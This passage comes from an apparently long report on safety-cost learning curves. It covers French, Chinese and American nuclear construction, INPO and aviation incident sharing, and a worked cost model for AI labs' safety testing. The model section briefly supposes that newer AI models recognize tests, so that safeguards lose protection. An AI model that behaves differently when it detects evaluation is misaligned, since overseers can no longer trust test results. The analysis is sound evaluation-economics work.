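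If that explanation is right, most of the Chinese savings came from cheaper suppliers rather than from experience building reactors. Liu tested whether costs fell with experience in the two most common Chinese designs and found no significant effect in one. Costs did fall in the other, the CPR, but its builders were also switching to Chinese suppliers and putting four or six reactors on a site instead of two. According to Power Magazine, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency recommends building several reactors on one site, or one design on several sites, as the most effective way to cut costs in the near term.

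The evidence for the role of Chinese suppliers has a weakness, though. Plants with a higher share of domestic content cost less, but Chinese companies calculate that share from the value of their contracts. If a plant uses Chinese work worth 50 and imports worth 100, and the price of the imports falls to 50, the plant's cost drops from 150 to 100 and its domestic share rises from a third to a half, even though nobody has replaced a foreign part. Some of the correlation could therefore come from how the share is calculated. The reports of cheaper Chinese parts are better evidence because they compare similar items.

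The Chinese costs have also not been officially audited. Liu assembled them from news reports, yearbooks, interviews and environmental filings, and tried to use final costs rather than initial estimates, which can be far too low. The Taishan plant, for example, cost about 70% more than first estimated. Liu then converted total investment to overnight cost by assuming an interest rate of 3.5% for every project. The resulting figures should be accurate enough to show a halving of costs, but not to show whether costs have risen or fallen slightly since.

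Even in China, the first units of new designs took longer to build and cost more. These were French and American reactors with more advanced safety features, which China adopted faster after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and a model it developed itself. Chinese costs stayed fairly steady overall, so a new design doesn't have to start a lasting rise like the one in France. But starting the new designs used up some of the money saved on the older reactors.

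### Why repetition didn't lower American costs

In the United States, costs rose within each of the four widely used reactor designs that Eash-Gates and colleagues examined, which seems to contradict all this. But different architect-engineers designed much of the rest of each plant outside the reactor. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also estimate that a firm building a design for the first time would save little directly from the industry's familiarity with it.

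Few American firms could build up experience with one design. When work began on an American reactor in the six-country data, its architect-engineer had completed an average of about two reactors of the same design, compared with about nine in France. EDF also managed its own projects, which in the two-country model lowered costs by about 23% for any utility that did so.

Delays raised the cost of American plants much more than any learning by firms lowered it. In the main version of Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's model, the delays after Three Mile Island raised that cost by about 69%. To offset the increase at a learning rate of about 8%, a firm would have needed about 68 times as much experience with its design, which no firm could have gained. In the version with patents, where delay adds less to the cost and learning is slightly faster, it would have needed about eight times as much,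 which a firm with a long run of identical orders might have gained.

Standard designs probably slowed the rise in nuclear costs in the United States, but by too little to show in the totals. New rules, unfinished plant designs and badly run sites all raised costs, and using a standard reactor could not prevent any of them.

### The argument for trying several designs first

A country that standardizes early may choose the wrong design and gain most of its experience building it. In 1996, the economists Paul David and Geoffrey Rothwell blamed a lack of standardization for the sharp rise in American costs, but they also saw a trade-off, which Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel describe as learning from varied reactors versus learning from similar ones. Building the same reactor repeatedly makes it cheaper, while building different ones shows which design is worth repeating.

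Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has three possible designs. Each has an even chance of costing 80 or 120 per reactor, and nobody will know which until one is complete. Each design also costs 50 to develop and license. If the country picks one design immediately, it should expect to pay 100 per reactor plus the 50. If it builds one of each, the chance that at least one turns out cheap is seven in eight, so it can expect to pay 85 for every reactor after the third. The two approaches break even at just under ten reactors:

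100n + 50 = 300 + 85(n - 3) + 150, so n ≈ 9.7

If the country plans to build five reactors, it should choose a design and accept the risk, but if it plans to build 50, it should experiment first. The example leaves out the savings from repeating a design, which would favor an early choice, and the years spent waiting for the first three reactors. It also assumes that all three designs are equally safe. The case for trying several would be stronger if their safety differed in ways that could be discovered only by operating them.

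France got much of the benefit of trying several reactor designs without paying for all of the trials. It had operated and then abandoned its own gas-cooled reactors, and it first ordered reactors under license from both Westinghouse and General Electric. It settled on the Westinghouse type only in 1975 and 1976, using plants in the United States as its models. EDF was repeating a design that American companies had already worked on at their own expense. No American companies had done that for the N4, and its problems appeared in France.

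Standardization also spreads defects. Grubler notes that when a French reactor design had a flaw, EDF had to make expensive repairs to every affected reactor in the series, as it did with the lids of its reactor vessels. The repairs did not push up operating costs, which stayed flat at about 0.13 francs per kilowatt-hour from 1984 until the late 1990s. One reason may be that engineers can work out a repair once and use it on the whole series. AI safeguards built to a common design carry the same risk of shared defects.

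An average cost doesn't always show how concentrated the risk is. Suppose each design has a 5% chance of a flaw serious enough to shut down every reactor that uses it. A country with 18 reactors, the number of CP1 reactors France built, would lose 0.9 of a reactor on average, whether they share one design or each has its own. With 18 designs, the country has about a 60% chance of losing at least one reactor but almost no chance of losing many. With one design, it has a 5% chance of losing all 18 at once and otherwise loses none. A country that gets three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power could cope with occasionally losing one reactor far more easily than with losing 18 at once.

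## How nuclear operators and airlines learn from each other's incidents

As new American nuclear plants became more expensive to build, existing ones became safer and more reliable. A year after the Three Mile Island accident, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, according to Claims Journal (2010). By 2010 the industry had produced more than 90% of its maximum possible output for three years. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, cite a fall in unplanned automatic scrams (emergency shutdowns) from 7.4 per plant in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990.

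The same accident and regulator shaped both records. They probably differ partly because a lesson usually costs less to apply in a finished plant than in a half-built one. In a finished plant, an operator can often change a procedure at once or replace a part at the next refueling. The operators also created an organization to share lessons with each other.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

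Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island showed them that an accident at one plant could damage the business of all the others. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a book about the reforms that followed, takes its title from this mutual dependence. Every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. It has about 375 staff, some on loan from utilities, and a budget of about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues. These figures come from a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that describes INPO's methods in detail but was written by INPO itself.

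About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant. A full review has usually taken 18 to 25 people, including staff from other utilities. They watch people work and see how operating crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5, and the utility's chief executive hears the results in person. *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, from World Nuclear News, reported that about 13,000 people had taken part in these reviews.

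The reviewers also learn from the plants they visit. In the Liberty program, Vice Admiral Vickery carried lessons from yard to yard himself. INPO instead sends hundreds of people a year who do the same jobs as the people they observe, so they can judge which methods would work at their own plants.

INPO can put pressure on a utility even though it cannot issue fines. Its chief executive can go to the utility's chief executive and then to the utility's board, and INPO can eventually suspend the utility's membership. It also shares its evaluations with the insurer that the utilities jointly own, and a poor result can raise a plant's premiums. If INPO finds a violation of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it makes sure the NRC hears about it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying that INPO's reviews are "way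 more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

The public doesn't see the scores. INPO argues that plant staff would be less frank if outsiders could use their words against them. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, consider this a good balance because ratings stay private while lessons about operating procedures become public. The advocacy group Public Citizen disagreed. It compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

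Secrecy also makes INPO's success hard to check. INPO aims to halve "consequential events" by 2030. It uses that term for incidents that could be precursors to more serious ones. In its January 2025 chapter for the NRC, INPO called this goal challenging. A year later, INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. These statements could both be true, but neither source gives the number of events.

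### From one plant's failure to a change at the others

When something goes wrong, the plant files a report that other members can read. The most urgent reports are due within six business days of the discovery and the rest within about 30 or 90 days. INPO's staff look for events that matter to other plants and may then issue a report of their own, at one of four levels:

| Level | Contents | What other plants must do |
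|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations after a significant event, a critical issue or a worsening trend | Carry them out |
| 2 | Recommendations on a broader concern that could affect safety or reliability | Carry them out |
| 3 | Notice of an important event and its lessons | Review it and act if appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of a trend | Review it and act if appropriate |

Only the first two levels create requirements, so a plant can tell the whole industry about a problem without imposing a new requirement on every other plant. INPO checks during its visits whether each plant's response to those requirements has worked.

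INPO's work on damaged fuel went from plant visits to a binding standard in about two years. Reactor fuel sits inside long metal rods, which can fail if, for example, debris in the cooling water wears through them. In 2017 and 2018, INPO sent teams of one INPO fuel specialist and two people from the industry to plants with recent failures. The teams recorded the causes and what each plant was doing about them. INPO sent its findings to all members in mid-2018, and in 2019 it issued a Level 2 report with a binding standard for eliminating failures caused by debris. The standard dealt with that specific cause instead of adding checks on everything to do with fuel. INPO doesn't say how many failures the standard prevented.

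INPO also sometimes withdraws extra scrutiny. Main generator failures that interrupted production or prolonged an outage doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the scrams caused by generator problems rose from about two a year across the industry to about five. INPO began special review visits in 2004 and suspended them once performance improved. When new generator problems appeared in 2016, it resumed monitoring, at first by adding the subject to its ordinary plant evaluations. If safety costs could only rise, INPO would have kept the special visits going throughout.

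The generator problem also shows what plants gain by pooling reports. With about 100 reactors in the country, five scrams a year is about one per reactor every 20 years, compared with one every 50 years at the earlier rate. Nobody at a single plant could have noticed that change from the plant's own records.

INPO has also reduced its demands on the best plants. In 2020 and 2021 it changed its monitoring to concentrate on the plants most likely to decline, and Place told Gallier that almost 70% of stations were in the category that gets the least attention. But INPO still adds standards, including two in 2024 on worker proficiency and on resilience to outside threats such as extreme weather.

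### Unplanned outages before and after Three Mile Island

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) tested whether American nuclear plants became less likely to shut down unexpectedly. It used data on 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants that began commercial operation before 1976. Most unplanned outages begin with a scram, a rapid reactor shutdown that puts heavy stress on equipment and gives operators another chance to make a mistake.

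Counting outages per year can mislead, because a plant that is already shut down cannot have one. The risk also changes with the time since the last start-up and the last refueling. The researchers therefore estimated the hazard, which is the risk of an unplanned outage at a given moment for a plant that is still running:

h(t) = h₀(t)·e^(α + βx)

Here t is the time since the plant started up, and h₀ is the pattern of risk common to all plants. The term x covers circumstances such as the time since refueling. The term α has a separate value for each plant in each period, so changes in α show whether a plant's risk rose or fell with other circumstances held constant. If α falls by 0.69, the risk halves.

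| Period | Average days from start-up to next shutdown | Average risk of an unplanned outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 26 | 1.00 |
| 1980–1985 | 33 | 0.80 |
| 1986–1991 | 53 | 0.51 |

The risk fell by about half, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 54%. The timing suggests that the plants' growing experience was not the only cause. Experience usually brings most of its gains early, but the risk fell by 20% between the first two periods and by another 36% between the second and third, when many of the plants were more than ten years old. This pattern fits the reforms after the accident, some of which took years to complete.

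The plants with the highest risk before the accident improved most. Of the 15 riskiest, 12 had a statistically significant fall in risk, compared with three of the 15 least risky. This would be expected if INPO and the NRC concentrated on weak plants and taught them methods that better ones already used. It could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be closer to average when measured again. David and colleagues reject this explanation because the best plants did not get worse, but an improvement at every plant could have hidden such a decline. However, regression to the mean could not explain why the average risk for all the plants fell by half.

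The study cannot separate the effects of shared learning from those of regulation. The industry's training staff grew eightfold between 1979 and 1989, and the number of full-scale control room simulators rose from 12 to 71 by 1988. The NRC also inspected plants more closely and kept several unsafe ones shut for years, which gave every other owner a strong reason to listen to INPO.

Unplanned outages are also an incomplete measure of safety. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the site's undamaged reactor had the lowest risk of all 47 plants by that measure. It had the same valve flaw that contributed to the accident, but the flaw had not caused frequent outages.

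### What safer operation cost and saved

Having fewer unplanned outages can pay for some of the work of preventing them. David and colleagues found that the 27 plants where risk fell significantly lost a combined 125 fewer days of operation a year to unplanned outages. That saved about $48 million a year in replacement power. The savings were about the size of INPO's entire 1985 budget of $44 million, but they would not have covered the extra trainers and simulators as well. At most of the other plants, unplanned outages cost more than before.

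For the industry as a whole, the first decade or so after the accident looks much worse financially. Rust and Rothwell found that forced outages became rarer but lasted so much longer that reactors spent a larger share of their time in them. Refueling also took longer, and operating and maintenance costs rose significantly. They estimated that owners lost over 90% of the profit they could have expected from continuing to run their existing plants. Safety rules were only part of the reason. State regulators had also become less willing to let utilities pass higher costs on to customers, and fossil fuels were getting cheaper. Owners still had reason to keep their plants open, because in 1990 the median nuclear plant cost 1.81 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with 2.25 cents for coal, excluding construction.

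The rise in output was worth far more in the long run. Suppose a plant costs 100 a year to own and run, however much electricity it produces. If its output rises from 60 to 90, the cost of each unit falls by a third, from 1.67 to 1.11. Incident learning was not the only cause of the industry's increase in output. Operators also lengthened the time between refuelings from 12 months to 18, and the industry average rises whenever an owner closes an unreliable plant.

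Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs roughly $10 million. If so, preventing one scram a year at each of 11 plants would pay for INPO. But Place is an INPO executive, and the estimate is much higher than the cost of replacement power in the older data, which was less than $400,000 per lost day.

### Formal risk assessment

Nuclear operators who hear about hundreds of incidents need a way to decide which ones matter. Probabilistic risk assessment helps by estimating what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. In 1988 the NRC began requiring every operator to examine its plants systematically for weaknesses, and operators chose this method.

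*Managing Safety-Related Disruptions* (Blanco, Caro and Corbett, 2019) analyzes more than 25,000 monthly event reports from 101 reactors between 1985 and 1998. It compares each reactor's record before and after its operator submitted the assessment, controlling for lasting differences between reactors and trends over time. The monthly number of safety-related events fell by 8% to 27%, depending on the estimate. The rate of recurring events, such as repeated failures of the same equipment, fell by 42%, which suggests that operators had become better at fixing a problem the first time. Every operator had to do an assessment, so the study had no comparison group, and other reforms in the same years could account for some of the improvement.

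The assessments seem to have been cheap for what they achieved. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?* puts the cost of one assessment at $329,000 to $988,000 and the accompanying fall in production costs at $20.6 million, both in 2001 dollars. But an assessment only identifies weaknesses, and the 20-to-1 ratio doesn't show how much operators spent correcting them.

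The article also attributes most of the fall in events to fewer recurring ones, but its figures don't support this. If total events fell from 100 to 88 and the recurring share fell from 4.5% to 1.8%, there were about three fewer recurring events, only a quarter of the total reduction. The rest must have come from preventing new problems.

### Reporting and ranking in aviation

Airlines have a similar reason to cooperate, because one airline's crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

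The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was partly a response to that crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report dangerous situations to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has that power, pays for the system and agrees not to fine people or suspend their licenses for a violation they reported within ten days. This immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a person who has broken the rules in the previous five years can still face a penalty.

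These reports reveal hazards well but are a poor way to measure them. A rise in reports about one airport might mean it has become more dangerous, or only that pilots there have become more willing to report. Anonymity also makes it harder for an investigator to ask follow-up questions.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry set up in the late 1990s, decides which hazards to tackle first. It includes airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. Its analysts study past accidents and estimate how much of the risk each possible fix would remove. The team then compares that benefit with the cost. In simplified form, the benefit is:

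risk removed = share of total risk × chance the fix works × share of aircraft that have it

Suppose, with invented figures, that accidents in which a plane flies into the ground while under the pilot's control account for 30% of the risk of dying in a crash. A warning device would prevent 90% of these accidents on aircraft that carry it, and 80% of aircraft will carry it, so it removes about 22% of the total risk. Extra pilot training that prevents half of these accidents would remove 15% of the total risk if it came first, but only about 4% once the device is in place. If a regulator added both after a crash, the training would still cost the full price but provide less than a third of the benefit it would have had alone. The team can see this overlap before anyone pays for the fixes if it ranks them together.

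The team's original goal was to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. The FAA reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but it credits new aircraft, regulations and other work as well as the team. The FAA also made some of the fixes mandatory, such as improved terrain warning systems, which airliners had to carry by 2005. The benefit of those systems is therefore not evidence of what airlines would have done voluntarily.

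Fatal crashes were also so rare that chance could noticeably change the result. A country that expects two fatal crashes in a given period still has about a 14% chance of having none. The long decline in deaths is real, but the 83% figure is only a rough measure of what the team achieved.

### Warnings that did not lead to action

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had an incident that other plants weren't warned about, and it later failed to act on a warning itself. In the first case, in September 1977, a relief valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his employer to warn its other customers, but no warning went out. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island faced a stuck valve of the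 same kind and made the same mistake.

By 2002 Davis-Besse had INPO's reports to draw on, and as early as 1988 the NRC had warned plants about corrosion from boric acid, which is present in the cooling water. In early 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC then asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse wait until February 2002. When workers there inspected the nozzles, they found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining held in the high-pressure water. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant's owner and the industry had failed to follow up properly on earlier experience.

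In 2003, after this and other corrosion problems, INPO began reviewing how plants controlled such leaks, and in 2004 it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*. Unlike the generator visits, the corrosion reviews grew, as INPO merged them with its steam generator reviews in 2012 and extended them to buried pipes and tanks in 2016. The expansion may be sensible in aging plants, but it also shows that INPO's requirements can accumulate.

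A company can also fail to learn from its own accidents. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes three dangerous incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. BP investigated and promised to apply the lessons but did not make the necessary changes across its refineries. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP had been reporting large falls in injuries and spills, but its managers had paid more attention to workers' personal safety than to the equipment that could cause an explosion. The reported improvements were misleading, as the low outage rate at the undamaged Three Mile Island reactor had been.

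Boeing's 737 MAX had a design fault that independent checks should have caught. One faulty sensor could make its flight control software push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees, whose company was in a hurry to sell the plane. The agency did not fully understand how powerful Boeing had made the software during development. INPO's reviewers also come from industry, but many work for other utilities, which would suffer from an accident at the plant under review and gain nothing from helping it stay on schedule.

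Incident reporting then failed too. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, so before the first crash pilots could hardly report a problem with it. In October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia struggled with the fault but landed safely. Their report left out important details, and the same aircraft crashed the next day, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

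### When reports lead to selective fixes

The systems that worked kept reporting a problem separate from deciding whether to impose a requirement. NASA can collect a pilot's report without making any rule, and INPO can circulate an account of an event without recommending anything. This separation limits costs and also encourages honest reporting, because people would have a good reason to keep quiet if every report led to a new inspection at their own plant. Adding costly requirements after each report could reduce safety by discouraging the reports it depends on.

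The people choosing the fixes also need a reason to care about both cost and risk. INPO's board consists mostly of utility executives, whose companies must pay for its requirements but would also suffer from an accident. They therefore have a reason to drop reviews that are no longer needed, but they are also likely to favor fixes that save money. Blandford and May found that the nuclear industry more often adopted lessons that made operations more efficient, such as better procedures, than lessons that required immediate spending to prevent a disaster that might never happen. A 1999 flood at the Le Blayais plant in France showed the danger that Japan's Fukushima plant would face in 2011, but Fukushima's owner had not built adequate defenses against a tsunami.

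A voluntary system probably needs backing from a regulator to secure expensive protection against rare disasters. The Deepwater Horizon commission similarly concluded that offshore oil companies would not reduce the risk enough without effective government oversight. The regulator also has to be willing to stop operations when a warning is serious. The NRC instead let Davis-Besse delay its inspection, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying.

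Someone must also check that a fix has reduced the danger itself. INPO's visits can show whether a plant has followed a recommendation, and scram counts can show whether common failures are becoming rarer. Neither can prove that a plant is safe from a kind of accident nobody has yet seen, so risk assessments and near-miss reports are useful even when the usual measures are improving.

Finally, companies have to believe that they share a reputation, and INPO is finding it harder to persuade newcomers of this. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, which Nieh has justified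 partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture. If the NRC extended the same trust to new operators outside INPO, it would be relying on peer reviews that nobody was carrying out.

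## How the mechanisms add up: a worked model

Practice makes safety work cheaper, but new requirements create more of it, so whether a lab's costs fall or rise depends on how fast each effect grows. A simple formula can illustrate how the two effects combine, but it doesn't estimate costs at AI labs. Some of the numbers come from records of aircraft and memory chips, and others are invented, because no lab has published the data needed to replace them.

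C(n) = R(n)·E(n)^(-b)

C(n) is what it costs a lab to make its nth release safe. R(n) is what the work required for that release would have cost at the first release. R(n) grows by a factor of g with each release, so if requirements grow by 5% per release, g is 1.05. E(n) is the experience the lab can still use. Forgetting lowers it and spillovers from other labs raise it. Setting b to 0.322 gives the 20% learning rate that Wright found for airplanes. A lab working alone pays 100 to make its first release safe.

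### When requirements overtake practice

Take a lab that forgets nothing and learns only from its own releases, so that E = n. If requirements grow by 5% per release, the second release needs 105 units of work, but the lab has twice the experience and pays only 84. To find where the cost stops falling, take logarithms:

ln C(n) = constant + n·ln g - b·ln n

The slope of this curve is ln g - b/n, which is zero at:

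n = b/ln g

With 5% growth, n is 6.6. The 7th release is the cheapest, at 72, and the 22nd costs more than the first. With 2% growth, n is 16.3, and the 16th release is the cheapest, at 55.

The cost eventually rises because each release adds a smaller percentage to the lab's experience, while new requirements add 5% to the cost every time. The second release doubles the lab's experience, but the 8th adds only a seventh, which saves 4.2%, less than the requirements add. By the 20th release, the saving has fallen to 1.6%. Faster learning would delay the rise but not prevent it. At a learning rate of 30%, the cheapest release would be the 11th instead of the 7th.

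Practice can offset steady percentage growth in requirements only if experience also grows by a steady percentage. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit Devendra Sahal with pointing out in 1979 that an experience curve produces a steady percentage fall in cost when cumulative output grows exponentially. Output grew roughly exponentially for most of the 51 products and technologies in their data. But a lab that releases models at a regular pace adds the same amount of experience each time, so its experience grows by a smaller percentage with each release. To cancel 5% growth in requirements, experience would have to grow by about 16% per release. By the 40th release, the lab would need about 370 times the experience it had at the first, but regular releases would give it only 40 times.

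Requirements may not grow by a steady percentage, though. If the lab instead adds 5 units of work at every release, the 9th release is the cheapest and the 30th costs 82, compared with 138 under 5% compound growth. The cost of later releases therefore depends heavily on whether a long list of requirements tends to produce more new ones than a short list does, for example because every test needs its own documentation and review.

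Measurements of this growth are scarce. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), the test suite for one application built on a language model grew from 59 scenarios to 133 over 38 runs, or about 2% per run. The application's success rate fell over the same period, which the paper attributes to harder tests. This is one product, and its developers ran the tests far more often than a frontier lab releases a model, so 2% is only an example of a possible value for g.

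Labs also loosen their rules. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in AI developers' safety frameworks, records one developer replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model. That change removes a potentially very expensive delay but adds the work of building and validating the mitigations, so a weaker rule can increase R.

### What sharing changes

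Now suppose that five equal labs release models at the same pace, and that each learns a quarter as much from another lab's release as from its own. Each lab's experience is then:

E(n) = n + 4 × 0.25 × n = 2n

Doubling experience lowers cost by 20%, so sharing makes every release cost 20% less than it would for a lab working alone. Because sharing lowers every cost by the same proportion, the turning point, where cost is lowest, stays at the same release.

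The spillover of 0.25 is close to an estimate for memory chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly data on seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. Chipmakers learn mainly by reducing the share of defective chips, which can fall from as much as 90% early in production to less than 10% later. The paper found a learning rate of about 20%, and a firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one. That is a spillover of about 0.33, which would save the five labs 24%. At the spillover of 0.1 used earlier for the shipyards, they would save 10%.

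Spillovers may also depend on firms choosing to share. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) estimate a similar learning rate, about 22%, and substantial learning across borders. They think the cross-border learning probably comes from deliberate acts such as licensing and joint research, and they warn that firms can cut it off. A lab that left the group would lose access to the others' new experience but could keep using the methods it had already copied.

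Sharing moves the turning point only if it changes how fast requirements grow. If a common standard cut the growth from 5% to 2% per release, the cheapest release would move from the 7th to the 16th. But sharing could also speed up the growth, if each lab adopted the others' checks and kept all its own. If requirements then grew by 8% per release, the labs would still save 20% at first, but by the 9th release each would be paying slightly more than if it had worked alone at 5%. Any permanent rise in growth would eventually wipe out a one-time saving, and even a rise from 5% to 6% would wipe out this one by the 25th release.

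### Adding forgetting

If a lab retains 61% of its experience from one release to the next, its experience follows this rule:

E(n) = 0.61 × E(n-1) + 1

The lab has 1 unit of experience at the first release, 1.61 at the second and 1.98 at the third, and its total always stays below 1/(1 - 0.61), or about 2.6. Even if requirements never grow, cost levels off at about 74. With five labs sharing, the limit on experience doubles to about 5.1 and cost levels off at about 59.

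The 61% is Lockheed's estimated retention over a year, which is probably too low for the time between two AI releases. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) finds that frontier labs' advances on a given benchmark come about 3.4 months apart on average. At Lockheed's rate, a lab working alone would keep 87% of its experience over 3.4 months and could get its cost down to about 52. But each release also changes the product. If only 70% of experience carries over to a new model, as between Lockheed's two versions of one airplane, the lab keeps 0.87 × 0.70, which is again about 61%. Some product changes may lose more experience than that. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips clearly helped with the next in only two of the seven generations, and even there the effect was weak.

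Combining 61% retention with a 20% learning rate is also pessimistic, because Benkard estimated much faster learning alongside that much forgetting. With Benkard's exponent of 0.63, cost would level off at 55 for a lab working alone and 36 with sharing.

When requirements grow as well, forgetting brings the turning point much closer. This table shows the cost of selected releases:

| Release | 5% growth, alone | 5% growth, sharing | 2% growth, alone | 5% growth, alone, 61% retained |
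|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 3rd | 77 | 62 | 73 | 88 |
| 7th | 72 | 57 | 60 | 100 |
| 16th | 85 | 68 | 55 | 154 |
| 30th | 138 | 110 | 59 | 304 |

In the last column, the 3rd release is the cheapest, and by the 7th the lab has lost all its savings from practice. After that, its experience hardly grows, so nearly all of the 5% growth in requirements adds to cost.

### When spending falls but protection costs more

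So far C(n) has measured only spending. Dividing it by P(n), the protection the lab gets at each release, gives the cost per unit of protection:

K(n) = C(n)/P(n)

Suppose a lab forgets nothing and its requirements grow by 5% per release, but its tests and safeguards lose 5% of their protection each time, perhaps because newer models recognize the tests. Its spending falls from 77 at the 3rd release to 72 at the 7th. Over those four releases, protection falls from 0.90 to 0.74 of its level at the first release. The lab's accounts would show efficiency improving with each release, even though the cost per unit of protection rose from 86 to 97.

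A steady loss of protection has the same effect as growth in requirements. If protection changes by a factor p per release, the turning point becomes:

n = b/ln(g/p)

With g at 1.05 and p at 0.95, n is 3.2, less than half of what it was for spending alone.

The formula also shows that a ratchet is wasteful when requirements grow faster than the protection they provide. If each release brings 5% more work and 5% more protection, g/p is 1 and the cost per unit of protection keeps falling as the lab learns. Protection can't keep growing forever if the danger stays the same, because a lab that already removes 90% of a risk can increase its protection by only a ninth. But a more capable model may create more risk to remove, and a longer list of tests could then be worth its cost.

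### What the formula leaves out

Suppose agreeing on a standard costs each of the five labs 50, half the price of a first release. With requirements growing by 5%, sharing saves each lab 52 over its first three releases, slightly more than the agreement cost. If the labs then had to negotiate again at the same price because of new kinds of models, each would save only 44 over the next three releases, less than the second agreement cost.

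The formula also ignores shared defects, such as a flaw in a common safeguard that exposes all five labs at once.

The formula underestimates the cost of new tests because it applies the lab's whole experience to every requirement. A new kind of test would restart the learning curve, as each new type of French reactor did, so a lab that often replaced its tests would save less than the table shows.

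If labs kept testing the same model, the falling price of computing would easily outweigh 5% growth in requirements. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year, which would roughly halve the computing cost of a fixed task between releases.

But a lab has to test its newest model, which usually costs more to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that a given score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the price of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or increased, because newer models are larger and generate much more text as they reason. Labs will benefit more from falling prices on tasks that a model of fixed ability can do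 well enough, such as grading answers to a standard test, but staff time may not get cheaper at all.

### What a lab would have to record

A lab could not fit this formula to its total safety budget. With 5% growth and no forgetting, the total stays within 2% of its lowest value from the 5th release to the 9th. It would look as if nothing was happening, although the lab was learning quickly and its requirements were growing just as fast. To separate the two, it would need to record the following at each release:

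- the cost of every test, safeguard and review in staff time, computing and days of delay, with one-time work such as writing software listed separately
- the wages and computing prices it paid
- the date of every requirement it added, changed or removed, and the reason
- how long ago it last ran each test, whether the tasks have changed since, and how many of the same people ran it
- the protocols, code and warnings it took from other labs, what it cost to adopt them, and the time its staff spent agreeing on standards
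- how many known flaws or dangerous abilities each test detected, how many attacks each safeguard stopped, and how many harmless requests it refused

The lab could estimate how fast it learns from tests that stay the same from one release to the next, and g from the dated list of requirements. It would also need the prices, because a general fall in cost is easy to mistake for learning, as Lafond and colleagues showed with wartime production. Eash-Gates and colleagues found a learning rate of -115% for American nuclear plants, which means that cost rose by 115% with each doubling. If the builders had been learning at 20%, everything else would have multiplied cost by about 2.7 at each doubling. Safety rules accounted for only part of that, so a lab that attributed every unexplained increase to new requirements would overestimate g.

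Retention is harder to measure, because a lab can detect it only when the gaps between runs vary. Comparing monthly tests with yearly ones would tell the lab more. The lab also needs a record of what it borrowed. When Goldberg and colleagues left out what chipmakers learned from firms abroad, the estimated learning effects were much smaller.

Even with good records, one lab has too few releases to estimate everything at once. Lafond and colleagues (2017) caution that with short records, fitting more than one parameter often makes forecasts worse. Tracking tests individually would help, since 40 tests over eight releases give 320 observations. However, tests run by the same staff on the same model are not independent. Labs could also pool their records. Gundlach and colleagues urge evaluators to publish the prices and computing resources behind their results, which would supply part of the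 first two items on the list. Measures of protection would be harder to publish, because a list of attacks that get past a safeguard is also useful to attackers.

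## Shared evaluation protocols for AI models

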